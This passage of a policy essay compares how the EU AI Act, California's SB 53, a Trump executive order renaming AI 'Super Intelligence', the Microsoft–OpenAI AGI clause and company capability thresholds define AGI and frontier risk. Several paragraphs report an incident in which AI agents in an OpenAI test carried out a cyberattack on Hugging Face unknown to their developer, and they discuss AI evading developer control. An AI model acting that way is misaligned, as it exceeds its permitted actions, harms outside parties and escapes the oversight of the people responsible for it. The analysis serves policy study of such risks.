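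The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It does not list those tasks or set a performance percentile, but an exact test is unnecessary because the basic duties for these models, such as documentation, are fairly light. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, although a company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

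A model like Astra easily meets all of these conditions once a company offers it in Europe, whether or not it is AGI. This layered approach avoids the worst problem of the Sanders–Casar definition, because a company whose model is wrongly included has to do extra paperwork and testing but does not lose its product.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to the question of supervision. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and defines a "catastrophic risk" by what such a model might do. There has to be a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of behaviour:

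- giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The first is misuse and doesn't require autonomy. The second depends on a lack of oversight at the time, however autonomous the system generally is. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can approve an agent's requests with little scrutiny, and a court would have to decide whether that counted as meaningful oversight.

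The attack on Hugging Face fits the second kind of behaviour, since agents carried out a cyberattack without anyone at OpenAI knowing. It did not cause harm on the scale of 50 serious injuries or, as far as anyone has reported, $1 billion in damage. It may still be relevant under the law, because the definition covers foreseeable risks as well as past disasters. But California's separate duty to report a loss of control applies when it causes death or bodily injury, so a harmless escape that revealed the same weakness could fall outside it.

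These laws and bills also differ on when they begin to cover a system. A definition that takes effect only at release comes too late for any danger that arises inside a laboratory. The main model in the July attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's deployment ban applies only when a system leaves its developer's custody, though the testing duty begins earlier. SB 53 covers risks from developing and storing a model, and Sanders and Casar would ban development outright.

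### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term a federal statute's existing definition of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

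The definition in Trump's order to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" covers spam filters and programs that recommend films. The order's opening section describes frontier systems that do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but the definition does not make that distinction. Trump explained the name change by saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, says the new name conveys the technology's "true capabilities".

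Taken literally, the phrase "human-defined objectives" excludes an AI that chose all its own goals from the definition of artificial intelligence, and therefore from the definition of Super Intelligence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also uses the phrase to define AI and bases its definition of superintelligence on that, so it might not cover the system people fear most. A court would probably say that somebody gave the system its first objective. The EU avoids the problem by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives" without specifying whose they are.

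The order has little immediate legal effect. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. Agencies need not alter existing regulations or contracts, and only Congress can change the statutory definition. In practice, though, the order causes confusion. In the same month, one American politician proposed prison for people who build superintelligence and another ordered agencies to apply that name to nearly every AI system in the country.

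The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress and assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some laws could stop covering systems they now cover, while a broader one would bring new systems under those laws.

Kratsios's deadline was 28 November 2026, and it is unclear whether he met it. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not require publication, so he could have delivered a proposal privately. Trump was still promoting the name that day. According to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*, he criticised a television host for saying "artificial" and claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory.

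### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained rights to use its technology, but not to use AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, using the definition in its Charter.

The arrangement was meant to stop a commercial partner from controlling a technology that OpenAI said should benefit everyone. But it let OpenAI decide whether AGI had been reached, and OpenAI had an interest in the answer because declaring AGI would allow it to withhold its best technology from Microsoft. The Charter's wording was loose enough to make such a declaration hard to disprove.

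In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but it doesn't measure any of the six properties. A narrow program might pass the test by placing advertisements very well, and a brilliant system would fail it if its owner gave the system away.

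OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. It would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

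The panel took the decision away from a party with a stake in it, but its members would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" includes and how to compare a machine with people across all of it. Given the disagreement about Astra, the choice of panel members could have decided the outcome.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft largely removed the question of AGI from their agreement. Both had the legal expertise and the incentive to define AGI precisely, but they found it easier to agree on dates and a payment cap. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Brockman's remark about AGI in September therefore did not cut off Microsoft's revenue.

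### Thresholds in place of AGI

AI companies' safety policies mostly avoid the word too. They set capability thresholds, levels of particular abilities that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have thresholds for AI that does AI research. These come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025, and the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026:

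| Company | How much research work AI can do | How much faster progress becomes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical": a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
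| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Dramatically speeds up that work, for example by fitting two years of earlier AI progress into one |

The first column tests for the loss of human involvement, and the second tests for a possible intelligence explosion. A policy needs both because fully automated research can still slow down, and progress can speed up without AI's help. In OpenAI's policy, meeting either of the two "Critical" conditions is enough to reach that level.

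By autumn 2026, frontier models seemed near the lower of these levels and short of the higher ones. OpenAI's "automated research intern" sounds much like the assistant described in its "High" threshold. Full automation is further away, since Anthropic found that none of the research work it measured was at the autonomous level.

Measures of speed give a late warning. If a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 took four, and OpenAI waited three months to confirm that the pace would last, three more generations would appear in that time. The "superhuman research scientist" criterion is meant to give an earlier warning, but it still requires a way to recognise one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were much better at engineering than at judgement, so a test of engineering alone could trigger the warning too soon, while a test of judgement takes experts days to mark.

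Capability thresholds have an advantage over a definition of AGI because each one links an ability to a danger and a response. When Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities without having to decide whether it was generally intelligent.

Company policies have weaknesses largely because the company itself writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can change the policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The 2026 version refers instead to large, top-tier teams, a much higher threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, since an AI that replaces one junior employee is not obviously a danger to the world. But a threshold offers less protection than it first appeared to if the company raises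 it as models approach it.

SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, goes further by including an outside auditor. The auditor could challenge a company's claim that a model is below a threshold, though the company might still have chosen the threshold. Arnold & Porter describe the auditor as one of four layers, along with controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent committee of the board. The firm adds that signatories could face legal action for deceptive practices if they break their promises.

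Capability thresholds also do not cover risks that do not come from a single model's abilities. The attack on Hugging Face depended partly on how OpenAI had designed and supervised its tests, and people could gradually lose influence without any model crossing a threshold.
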